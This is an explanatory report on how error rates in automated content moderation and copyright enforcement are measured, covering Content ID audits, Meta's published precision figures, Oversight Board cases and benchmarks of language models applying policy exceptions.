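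The number of links reported fell from about 550 million a month between May and September to 394 million in October. Much of the drop came from Link-Busters, a company that sends notices for large book publishers. It went from reporting around 280 million links a month to 94 million in October and 42 million in November.

The 2013 percentages are a poor guide to these numbers because the senders have changed. Link-Busters alone reported 3.2 billion of the roughly 5 billion links in 2025. According to TorrentFreak, it has a good record for accuracy because it targets almost entirely a small set of pirate libraries. The overall error rate could therefore be well below 4 percent. But at this volume, even a 1 percent error rate would mean more than 50 million bad requests a year.

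Google's statistics don't measure the error rate either. In 2025 Google removed about 54 percent of the reported links from its results. Another 35 percent were not in its search index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8 percent repeated earlier requests. It took no action on about 3 percent, a category that includes the errors it caught. TorrentFreak reports that Google is good at spotting mistakes about sites with an established audience and reputation, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. Small sites have less protection. In July, *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* (Southern, 2026) reported that false complaints were still removing live pages from search results before anyone had resolved the dispute.

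The "not in index" category has also made the totals harder to interpret. It grew from about a quarter of reported links in May 2026 to 54 percent in November, largely because of Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Between 80 and 94 percent of the links Aylo reported each month were not in the index. A reviewer repeating the 2013 study would have to decide whether to count a request to block a page Google has never listed the same as a request to remove one that people can find.

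### Uploading music of known status

Notices sent to a search engine are little help in studying Content ID, because most Content ID claims are made by software and never become DMCA notices. Test uploads are more useful. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, ran an early, informal test. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes how he posted a video about his collection of copyright-free recordings, with some of the music playing behind his voice, and received a claim within three minutes. He then opened a second account to upload more excerpts and quickly received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. His uploads showed that such claims were easy to provoke, but did not measure how common they were.

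In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They uploaded more than 10,000 videos containing music, according to *IPSC*, law professor Tushnet's notes on Bechtold's 2025 conference talk. They set every video to private, so that no viewer could complain, and recorded how Content ID responded.

Recorded music usually involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the particular recording. Bach's cantatas are in the public domain, but an orchestra that recorded one last year owns the rights in its recording.

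#### Free recordings

To test for over-enforcement, the researchers used recordings of public domain compositions that the performers had released under Creative Commons licenses, standard licenses that let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Nobody owned the compositions and the owners of the recordings had given permission, but Content ID placed claims on about 45 percent of the recordings.

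This false positive rate is very high, but the test covers one kind of music, which is probably a small part of what people upload, so the result does not mean that 45 percent of all Content ID claims are wrong. The precision formula shows how the share of correct claims depends on how much uploaded music is free to use. Suppose that Content ID claims 45 percent of free music and 55 percent of protected music, roughly the rates in the audit, and that every claim on protected music is correct. If half of all uploaded music were free to use, about 55 percent of claims would be correct. If only a tenth were free, about 92 percent would be correct. In both cases, someone who uploads a free classical recording faces the same 45 percent risk of a wrongful claim.

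#### Protected tracks

The researchers also sampled 4,000 protected tracks from Spotify across different levels of popularity and kinds of publisher. Content ID placed no claim on 45.4 percent of them. Bechtold and colleagues call this under-enforcement and attribute it mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. The claim rate was 37.5 percent higher for major labels than for smaller ones, and four companies made more than half of all the claims. A small label that doesn't qualify for direct access can send takedown notices itself or pay a distributor, which typically keeps 20 to 30 percent of the revenue.

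The 45.4 percent is weaker evidence than the figure for free recordings. An owner is allowed to ignore unlicensed copies, so a missing claim isn't necessarily an error. Tushnet added at the talk that Spotify fills playlists with a good deal of its own music and may not care whether anyone copies it to YouTube. The figure also doesn't show that the matching software is poor at recognizing songs, because the software can't recognize a song if the label has never supplied a reference file for it.

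#### Different countries

Some compositions are out of copyright in the United States but still protected in the European Union. The US term for older published works is 95 years from publication, while the EU term usually runs for 70 years after the author's death. Claims on these works should apply in Europe but not in the United States. Content ID applied the claim worldwide in 60 percent of cases.

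All these tests can be settled by checking a record, such as a publication date, a composer's date of death or a license. The audit shows that Content ID often fails on the exceptions that should be easiest to check. It did not test parody, criticism or quotation, so it doesn't measure how often Content ID claims videos that are fair use.

### How a good match becomes a wrong claim

Bechtold told his audience that the technology works well and that the institutional arrangements around it cause the errors. The system wrongly claimed almost half of a test set, but the steps of a typical case help explain his view.

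Suppose a pianist records a Chopin waltz and releases the recording under a Creative Commons license, but a record company has already given Content ID its own recording of the same waltz. The two performances have the same notes, often at nearly the same speed, and the matching tolerates small differences. According to Tushnet's notes, Content ID cannot distinguish between different performances of Bach, and the same would apply here. Content ID correctly matches the music in the two files, but then treats the record company as the owner of the music in the pianist's video, although the company owns only its own recording.

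A false claim to the composition produces the same result, since a fingerprint doesn't show that Chopin's compositions are out of copyright. Bechtold blamed many of the wrong claims on "copyright trolls". LatinAutorPerf made the most claims in the audit, three times as many as Universal, the next most frequent claimant. An audience member objected that trolls enforce real rights too aggressively, while claiming rights one doesn't have is fraud. The number of claims doesn't show whether a claimant acted in bad faith, since outdated ownership data can also produce many wrong claims.

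A claimant has little reason to stop making wrongful claims. An uploader with a small audience may lose only a few cents of advertising revenue and decide that a dispute isn't worth the trouble, while the claimant collects those cents from many videos.

A valid claim can become wrong when the copyright expires. "Yes! We Have No Bananas", a popular song from 1923, entered the US public domain at the start of 2019. Techdirt's *Universal Music Claims Copyright Over Newly Public Domain* (2019) describes a video, posted to mark the occasion, that received a claim naming several music publishers. A system that stored the publication date could have ended US claims on the composition automatically on January 1. It would still need to handle new arrangements, which can have their own copyright.

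#### Murphy Campbell's recordings

In 2026 someone made copyright claims on a musician's own performances. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes the case of Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina singer who performs traditional Appalachian songs. In January she found AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. On March 25, a person using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but they served as references for claims on several of Campbell's own videos. YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the "copyright owners" of the music in her performance of "Darling Corey".

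The songs were in the public domain (one, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s), but Campbell's recordings belonged to her. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, said that a claim requires an exact match and that AI had played no part in it. He theorized that someone had noticed her recordings were missing from the databases used to recognize music and had registered them first. If so, the software correctly identified Campbell's recordings in her videos but sent the money to the wrong person.

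Checking dates might have prevented this, although better matching would not have. Campbell's videos were already on YouTube when the reference was submitted. An earlier upload doesn't prove ownership, because pirates often post a work before its owner registers it. But it is a good reason to have a person review a new reference before anyone uses it to claim money from older videos.

Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said that only 0.02 percent of the more than 6 million claims Vydia had filed, or about 1,200, were found to be invalid. This is compatible with the audit's 45 percent. LaManna's figure counts the errors that came to light among all of Vydia's claims, most of which may well be on music its clients own, while the audit deliberately tested music that should have had no claims.

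### Tracking parodies

Fair use and similar exceptions are harder to study with test uploads. Researchers could instead follow a sample of existing parodies and count how many are taken down after copyright complaints. The resulting takedown rate would not be an error rate, because some parodies do infringe copyright. It would also miss parodies that stay online while a Content ID claim sends their advertising revenue to the owner of the original song.

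## Measuring wrongful removals by automated moderation

A researcher can check whether a copyright claim on a Bach cantata is wrong by looking up when Bach died and who made the recording. There is no similar record of whether a post condemns a slur or repeats it, so someone has to read the post and decide, and readers disagree.

Estimates of how common rule-breaking material is can depend heavily on the people who label it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes these estimates by having reviewers label samples. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labeled the samples. If retraining reviewers can change a figure for nudity by about half, it could easily change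 one for sarcasm or condemnation.

Outsiders also can't check the platform's judgments, because they rarely see what it removed. Researchers studying takedown notices had the Lumen archive, but platforms don't deposit posts removed under their own rules in any comparable archive. Test uploads are also harder to use for these rules, because a researcher who posted slurs to see what happened would expose real users to them, and people might disagree about which test posts the rules permit.

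### What a sound measurement needs

To measure its error rates reliably, a platform would draw two random samples, one of posts its system removed and one of posts it left alone. The second sample is needed to estimate recall and the false positive rate, and it must be large because violations are rare. If one untouched post in a thousand breaks a rule, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations. The platform can save effort by oversampling posts that a classifier scored as suspicious and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

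People should then relabel both samples without knowing the original decision, since a labeler who knows that a post was removed may look for a reason to agree. They need to see what the post replied to and know its language and dialect well. At least two people should label each post independently, and the platform should publish how often they disagreed. A third person can break ties, but the majority label then hides that the post was debatable. Counting only the removals that every labeler considers wrong gives a useful minimum.

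The results should cover each language and each exception separately, but a simple random sample contains too few posts from the rare categories to do this. If 1 percent of removed posts quote a slur to condemn it, a sample of 1,000 removals will contain about ten such posts. Estimating their error rate to within five percentage points can take about 385 of them.

A platform looking for removed posts that may fall under an exception could start with user appeals. When Meta removes a post as hate speech, the user can appeal and explain the post's purpose. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a 2024 paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, reports that Meta received more than seven million such appeals in February 2024. About 80 percent of the users gave a reason, and one in five of those said they had meant to raise awareness,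 which comes to over a million appeals. Some of these users were surely wrong or lying, and the figures leave out people who never appealed.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home, and software began to remove videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much. It chose to remove too much for sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety.

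According to its transparency figures, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled from about 25 to about 50 percent. The number of videos restored after an appeal therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 41,000 to 160,000. This is probably because the software made more mistakes without people to check it. Uploaders are unlikely to have simply become more willing to complain, because the appeal rate hardly changed.

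The same figures give only a wide range for the share of removals that were wrong, too wide to be of much use. The 160,000 restored videos were 1.4 percent of all those removed, which is roughly the minimum share. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would be about 50 percent. The true share is probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Careful relabeling of a random sample of 400 removals would have estimated it to within five percentage points. YouTube began returning decisions to human reviewers that September.

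### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time, according to news reports on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the second part of a series for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opens with this statistic.

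The 77 percent figure makes sense if it means that 77 percent of the posts Facebook's systems deleted in Arabic were not terrorist content, which is a precision of 23 percent. The wording could also mean that Facebook deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent posts in Arabic, but that can't be right, since hardly anyone could then have used the site in that language. The figure circulated without a sample size or an account of who had relabeled the posts, so it's impossible to calculate a margin of error.

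The software may have processed Arabic poorly, but a low base rate could also explain the low precision. People in areas with armed groups post about them constantly, to share news, mourn or condemn, and only a small share of those posts supports the groups.

Other evidence supports this. At the Oversight Board's request, a human rights review examined how Meta moderated posts during the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to Quartz, the review found that "Arabic content had greater over-enforcement". Quartz also reported that Meta's filter was poor at telling posts that discuss or condemn Hamas from posts that support it. The Board has also asked Meta to evaluate its automated enforcement of the policy on dangerous organizations, which covers such posts. In a later decision, the Board wrote that Meta had declined, and it called errors of this kind "all too frequent".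 The evaluation could have produced a better figure than the leaked one.

### Written exceptions that automation missed

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes a clear individual case of wrongful removal. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. Five of the image's eight captioned photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity identified it correctly and removed the post, even though Facebook's policy expressly allowed uncovered nipples for "breast cancer awareness".

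The software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The user appealed without success. Facebook learned of the error only when the Board chose the case, and it restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended. The company then argued that the Board should drop the case because nobody disagreed any longer. The Board refused and recommended that Facebook continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals. It also asked the company to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reversed.

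In July 2021 Meta improved Instagram's ability to detect text about breast cancer in images. Its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent an extra 2,500 posts to human review that the system would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many of them the reviewers left up, so the number of mistakes avoided is unknown. The figure still suggests that a platform can wrongly remove many permitted posts through one missed exception without anyone noticing a change in the overall error rate. The problem also persisted, and in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), another case about breast cancer awareness, the Oversight Board had to refer back to its earlier recommendations, including the audit.

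Some wrongful removals that look like software failures begin with human error. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest and depicted police violence. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to one of Meta's "Media Matching Service banks", collections of material on which Meta has already made a decision. The matching software then worked as designed and removed every copy it found. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case.

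The speed of automation made that mistake much worse, but a better classifier would not have prevented it. Meta had the evidence in its own appeal results, and would have found the error early with an alert for any banked image whose removals were mostly overturned.

In a third kind of case, a platform deliberately accepts more errors. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza. A classifier took down a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and software rejected the user's appeal. The Board wrote in its 2024 paper that the lower thresholds led to "drastic removal of non-violating content".

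The Board picks cases because they raise important questions, so its decisions can't show how common these failures are. They are better evidence about causes, because the Board can ask Meta questions that outside researchers can't.

### Meta's published error rate

In December 2025, Meta began publishing an estimate of how many of its removals are correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. People relabel a sample of posts that Meta acted on. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third resolves any disagreement. The estimate covers most of Meta's enforcement.

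Meta's method comes close to one half of the measurement described above. Meta takes a random sample of removals, but labelers who receive only removed posts can easily guess the original decision, and Meta doesn't mention mixing in posts it had left up to prevent this. It also publishes a single worldwide figure for each platform, with no breakdown by language or exception.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Meta described the mistakes both as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in every thousand posts produced. The second figure makes the error rate look much lower because it counts hundreds of billions of posts that the system never acted on. Nightingale, of the news site *The Post Millennial*, puts the quarter's false positives at more than 36.5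 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

A falling number of mistakes is weaker evidence of improvement than rising precision. Meta said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, after it loosened its rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta did not explain the calculation, and that spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. Even with no change in precision, that drop would have halved the number of wrongful spam removals. Social Media Today made the same general point about Meta's later figures, that a platform that removes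 much less will make fewer mistakes.

Who labels the sample may change next. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure how common violations are. If it also used AI to measure precision, the model that labels the sample might misread the same posts as the model that removed them. Measured precision would then rise because wrongful removals were counted as correct, as happened when the labelers in the earlier example of 1,000 posts forgot an exception, and no user would benefit.

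### Language models take over human reviews

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The rules would not change. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The new systems would handle the languages of 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

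Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It promises to deploy a model only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods. The early results were impressive, but most of them concerned fraud:

- The systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
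- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80 percent.
- In a broader test, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent.

These results show little about how automated moderation handles exceptions. Stealing a password is almost never legitimate, so that category has few exceptions to test. Parody can resemble impersonation and is lawful, but a fall in user reports wouldn't show whether parody accounts had been removed along with the impostors. Only the result for sexual solicitation included a figure for mistakes.

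By June, large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to the *Financial Times* reporting cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Wallace also cites the newspaper for Meta's goal of 90 percent or more automation for some categories of violation by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the same 50 percent figure, but the headline goes further than the goal Wallace describes, since other categories could keep most of their reviewers. The 50 percent covers only work that used to go to people, and older classifiers and matching systems were already making most moderation decisions by themselves.

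Meta says the models are better than the people they replace. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when they enforce the rules, and find 10 percent more violations. A system that improves on both measures is better overall, because it isn't trading one kind of error for the other.

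The gain is modest, however. If 91 percent of human reviewers' removals are correct, 100 removals include 91 violations and 9 wrongful removals. Finding 10 percent more violations with 13 percent fewer wrongful removals would raise the share of correct removals to about 93 percent, so roughly one removal in 14 would still be wrong. This calculation assumes that by "mistakes" Meta means wrongful removals, which its statement does not make clear. Meta also gives no sample size, list of policies or results by language.

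Several Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a different account in November 2026, which Harrison Dupré summarizes. They said that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Wallace reports that some employees had also warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

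These employees probably see an unrepresentative set of cases, because the mistakes that reach them tend to be the difficult or embarrassing ones. They gave no error rates, and some may fear for their jobs. But their account and Meta's numbers could both be accurate if the models were better on ordinary posts and worse on the minority that need context.

### The incidents of fall 2026

Two disputes during the elections that fall drew attention to Meta's automation. Neither is good evidence about exceptions.

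The first concerned No Kings, a coalition that organizes protests against President Trump. On October 17, during a national day of action, Meta suspended its Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. According to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026), the account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organizers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. That evening, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting very often can trigger automated systems.

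The next day Stone said instead that Meta's network security systems had reacted to a tool, based on Anthropic's AI model Claude, that was reading profiles and posts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also says that "reading" activity set off the security system. If this is right, the suspension had nothing to do with what the coalition had written, and a system that understood political speech perfectly would have made the same mistake. The coalition also said it had received reports of restrictions on posts about the protests and early voting, which the security alert alone wouldn't explain.

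The second dispute, in Brazil, involved several kinds of problems. On October 10 the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. One piece of evidence was that Meta's automatic translation had turned users' "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" This was a failure of language understanding, but it changed the meaning of a comment rather than removing it.

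The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. According to a *Folha de S.Paulo* report cited by Wallace, Meta's staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment as well. On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). In early November, after Lula had won the runoff, the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta, and the cause of the restrictions remained in dispute.

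The breast cancer case is therefore better evidence of a missed exception than either of these more famous incidents. In both, the public depended on Meta to say what had gone wrong, and in the No Kings case Meta changed its explanation overnight. A platform could reduce this dependence by recording which system acted, what signal triggered it and which rule it applied, and by giving that record to the affected user or an independent auditor.

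### What an average error rate can hide

An overall error rate can hide errors on exceptions, as in the earlier example of 1,000 posts. It can therefore improve while those errors increase. In the following invented example, people and a language model review the same 10,000 posts.

| Kind of post | Number | Errors by people | Errors by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 2,000 | 400 left up | 240 left up |
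| Permitted without an exception | 7,800 | 560 removed | 422 removed |
| Permitted by an exception | 200 | 40 removed | 100 removed |

The model finds 1,760 violations, 10 percent more than the 1,600 the people find. It wrongly removes 522 posts, 13 percent fewer than the 600 they wrongly remove. Its precision is 77 percent, compared with 73 percent for the people. An operator who looked only at these totals would have good reason to switch to the model.

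But people who quote a slur to condemn it, or post a medical photograph, now lose their posts half the time, up from a fifth. The model could remove 178 of the 200 posts in the last row, or 89 percent, and still make no more wrongful removals in total than the human reviewers did.

Meta's figures don't show that this has happened. The last row could just as well have improved, since a model with the written exception in its prompt may apply it more consistently than a tired reviewer with a few seconds per post. Independent tests of how models handle exceptions are better evidence than an average reported by the platform.

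Similarly, an average can hide poor accuracy in one language. Suppose Arabic accounts for 3 percent of a platform's removals and only 23 percent of those are correct, as in the leaked Facebook figure. If 93 percent of removals in all other languages are correct, the platform can truthfully report a worldwide precision of 91 percent.

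## Testing language models on exceptions in content policies

Anyone who plans to use a language model to enforce a written policy can test the model first. The tester needs the policy, a set of posts that people have labeled under it, and the same prompt the real system will use. The model judges each post, and the tester counts the errors. Unlike Meta's published averages, such a test can show the errors on each exception separately, although few published tests do.

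### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

ModerationBench is a public test built from 4,000 posts on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels anyone can download. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected four groups of 1,000 posts:

- posts drawn at random;
- posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labeled;
- unlabeled posts that closely resembled labeled ones;
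- posts from verified organizations, such as newspapers, universities and government bodies.

Two of the researchers independently judged every post, and the team settled the disagreements, in most cases by asking a third member. They called a post unsafe if it needed one of Bluesky's labels, which include "porn", "threat" and "rude". An unsafe post doesn't always have to come down, since Bluesky allows adult content that carries a label. By this standard, 2.7 percent of the random posts were unsafe.

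Each model then received one of four versions of the policy. The shortest had only a one-sentence definition of each label, 242 words in all. A second added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the rules. A third added detailed rules instead, and the longest, at about 3,000 words, included all three parts.

The detailed rules contain most of the exceptions to particular labels. For example, the definition of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", but the detailed rules allow crude language as exaggeration or exasperation if it does not attack a person or group, so a user may swear at a broken printer. Under "threat", these rules exempt dark humor and hyperbole with no clear threatening intent.

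With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human labelers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged. It also raised their F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, by up to 25 percent. When the guidelines were also added, some models flagged slightly more posts.

This is good evidence for giving a model more than definitions, but weaker evidence about exceptions, because the detailed rules also spell out what each label covers and no version of the prompt added or removed only the exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers pieced together the details from its transparency report and the documentation of an image classifier it uses. A platform testing its real instructions might get better results.

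#### A thousand random posts

With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on the random posts. At those rates, if 27 of 1,000 posts are unsafe, the model flags about 33 posts, of which about 18 are unsafe and 15 are safe. GPT-5.6 Terra had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.58.

| System | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Unsafe posts missed |
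|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51 | 16 | 35 | 11 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 3 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

These counts are approximate. The published recall figures fit a total of 24 unsafe posts better than 27. With 24, Gemini would have flagged about 29 posts, 13 of them wrongly, and GPT-5.6 would have flagged about 45, 31 of them wrongly.

Nearly half of Gemini's flags and about two-thirds of GPT-5.6's are wrong, although their false positive rates are only about 1.5 and 3.6 percent. On the unlabeled posts that resembled labeled ones, 35 percent of which were unsafe, their precision was 0.80 and 0.72. A vendor that tested only on such posts would lead buyers to greatly overestimate how often a flag is right.

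The test has too few unsafe random posts to rank the models on recall. The difference between 0.67 and 0.58 is only two posts and could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 15 and 35 wrongful flags is unlikely to be.

Bluesky's deployed system flagged almost nothing in this group but was right each time. It combines human moderators, who handle labels such as "rude" and "threat", with an image classifier set to very high thresholds. An image gets the self-harm label only if it scores at least 0.96. Majumdar and colleagues stress that Gemini's F1 score was nearly triple that of the deployed system, at 0.60 against 0.22, but F1 doesn't account for how a flag affects a user. In 1,000 random posts, Gemini would find about 15 more unsafe posts than the deployed system and add about 15 wrongful flags. That may be a good trade if a flag only puts a warning over an image, but not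 if it deletes the post. At the same rate, Gemini would have produced about 17 million wrongful flags across the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers counted between March and December 2025.

#### Posts from organizations

When given the full policy, Gemini, GPT-5.6 and the two best open-weight models in the test, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, flagged none of the 1,000 posts from verified organizations. Human labelers also found nothing unsafe in them. This is reassuring for newspapers and universities, but organizations seldom swear at objects or tease friends, so their posts rarely test the exceptions for crude language. The wrongful flags in the random group were on posts by the general public.

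Among the other models, Llama 4 flagged about 2 percent of organizations' posts, and Llama Guard 4, a version that Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, flagged 4.5 percent even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.24 with that policy, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary Llama 4. A model trained specifically for safety may therefore be a poor choice for a policy with its own exceptions.

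ModerationBench also leaves out the conversation around each post. This doesn't matter for the bus post, but it would for the neighbor's reply, "This old ___ is fine, thanks for asking", because the model would not see what she was replying to.

### When one model cites the exception

Majumdar and colleagues also gave the models the same policy text and asked each one to explain its decisions and quote the parts that supported them. When Gemma 4 labeled a post "rude" and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of "rude", while Qwen more often quoted the exception. Similarly, GPT-5.6 cited the notes on exceptions more often than Gemini did.

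A model that cites the exception is not necessarily right. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen, choosing one model, both or neither. On the posts that one model called rude and the other safe, the two reviewers agreed about which decision was better only 40 percent of the time, and about which model had the better support in the policy 60 percent of the time. Many of these posts probably have no clear right answer, and a platform could use disagreements between models to decide which posts a person should see.

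A quoted exception is also weak evidence of why a model left a post up. The researchers asked for the quotations after the model had given its decision, so it could have picked any sentence that fitted that decision. An auditor can test whether the exception mattered by deleting it from the policy and running the post again. If the decision stays the same, the exception probably wasn't the reason for it.

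The longer policy changed few decisions overall. About 95 percent of Gemma's decisions on random posts, and 96 percent of Qwen's, were the same under all four versions. High agreement is expected because most random posts are harmless under any version of the policy. But when models flag only a few posts in a hundred, changing 4 or 5 percent of decisions can remove a large share of the flags.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

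The exception for reclaimed slurs is harder to test because it depends on who is speaking and to whom. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) audits this exception using 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labeled the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory, with at least five people judging each post, and the audit used the majority label. About 59 percent were reclaimed.

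The eight systems were four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four models built for moderation. All date from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. They are useful mainly to platforms that still run such models and as evidence about the method.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Nearly all scored below zero on the slur used against Black people. A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59 percent of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra instructions. WildGuard, a model designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

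#### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang found that the extra instructions, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Without the definitions, explanations differed across the three slurs and referred to features of the post such as emoji and hashtags. With them, explanations for reclaimed use converged on words from the prompt, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

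The decisions changed less consistently. Definitions brought GPT-4o's and Gemma 2's decisions closer to the community's labels but made Llama 3.1's worse. Explanations and decisions have no common scale, so saying that the explanations changed more is partly a judgment. Still, an operator who read only the explanations would have thought that the models had learned the distinction.

The prompt with definitions also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. The human labelers had made the same assumption, but the basic prompt didn't mention it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this added fact about the speaker rather than from the definitions. The remaining errors are also more significant because the models were still often wrong despite having a fact that a real platform usually lacks.

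ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models, showed the largest gain when the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the sentence also lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model was flagging less rather than distinguishing the two kinds better. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it did get slightly better at distinguishing them, but a platform that looked only at the F1 score would miss the extra abuse the change let through.

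### Tests on newer models

In June, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on written exceptions. It used 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots instead of social media posts, and its policies averaged about 20 rules. The model had to list exactly the rules each conversation broke. In the easiest version, each rule applied on its own. A harder version added exceptions, which waive a violation in stated circumstances, and conditions, which impose an extra requirement.

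GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0 percent of the easier cases and 35.3 percent of the harder ones. One mistake anywhere in the list makes the whole answer wrong. If a policy has 20 rules and errors are independent, these scores correspond to error rates of about 3 percent per rule in the easier cases and 5 percent in the harder ones. The test doesn't show how much of the increase came from exceptions and how much from conditions.

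In a third version, the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terms so that a model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about harmful content. GPT-5.5's score fell to 12.9 percent. Real policies use familiar words but can give them unusual meanings, and a model may apply the usual meaning instead. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with an older model, GPT-4o mini, which flagged an insult in a test where the rules permitted some insults. Its explanation was that the rules did not allow the insult.

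In *Case as Judge*, a study from November, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the exceptions that applied to a fixed set of posts. They collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also called RedNote. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. Four new exemption rules then changed the correct level for 10,000 of them.

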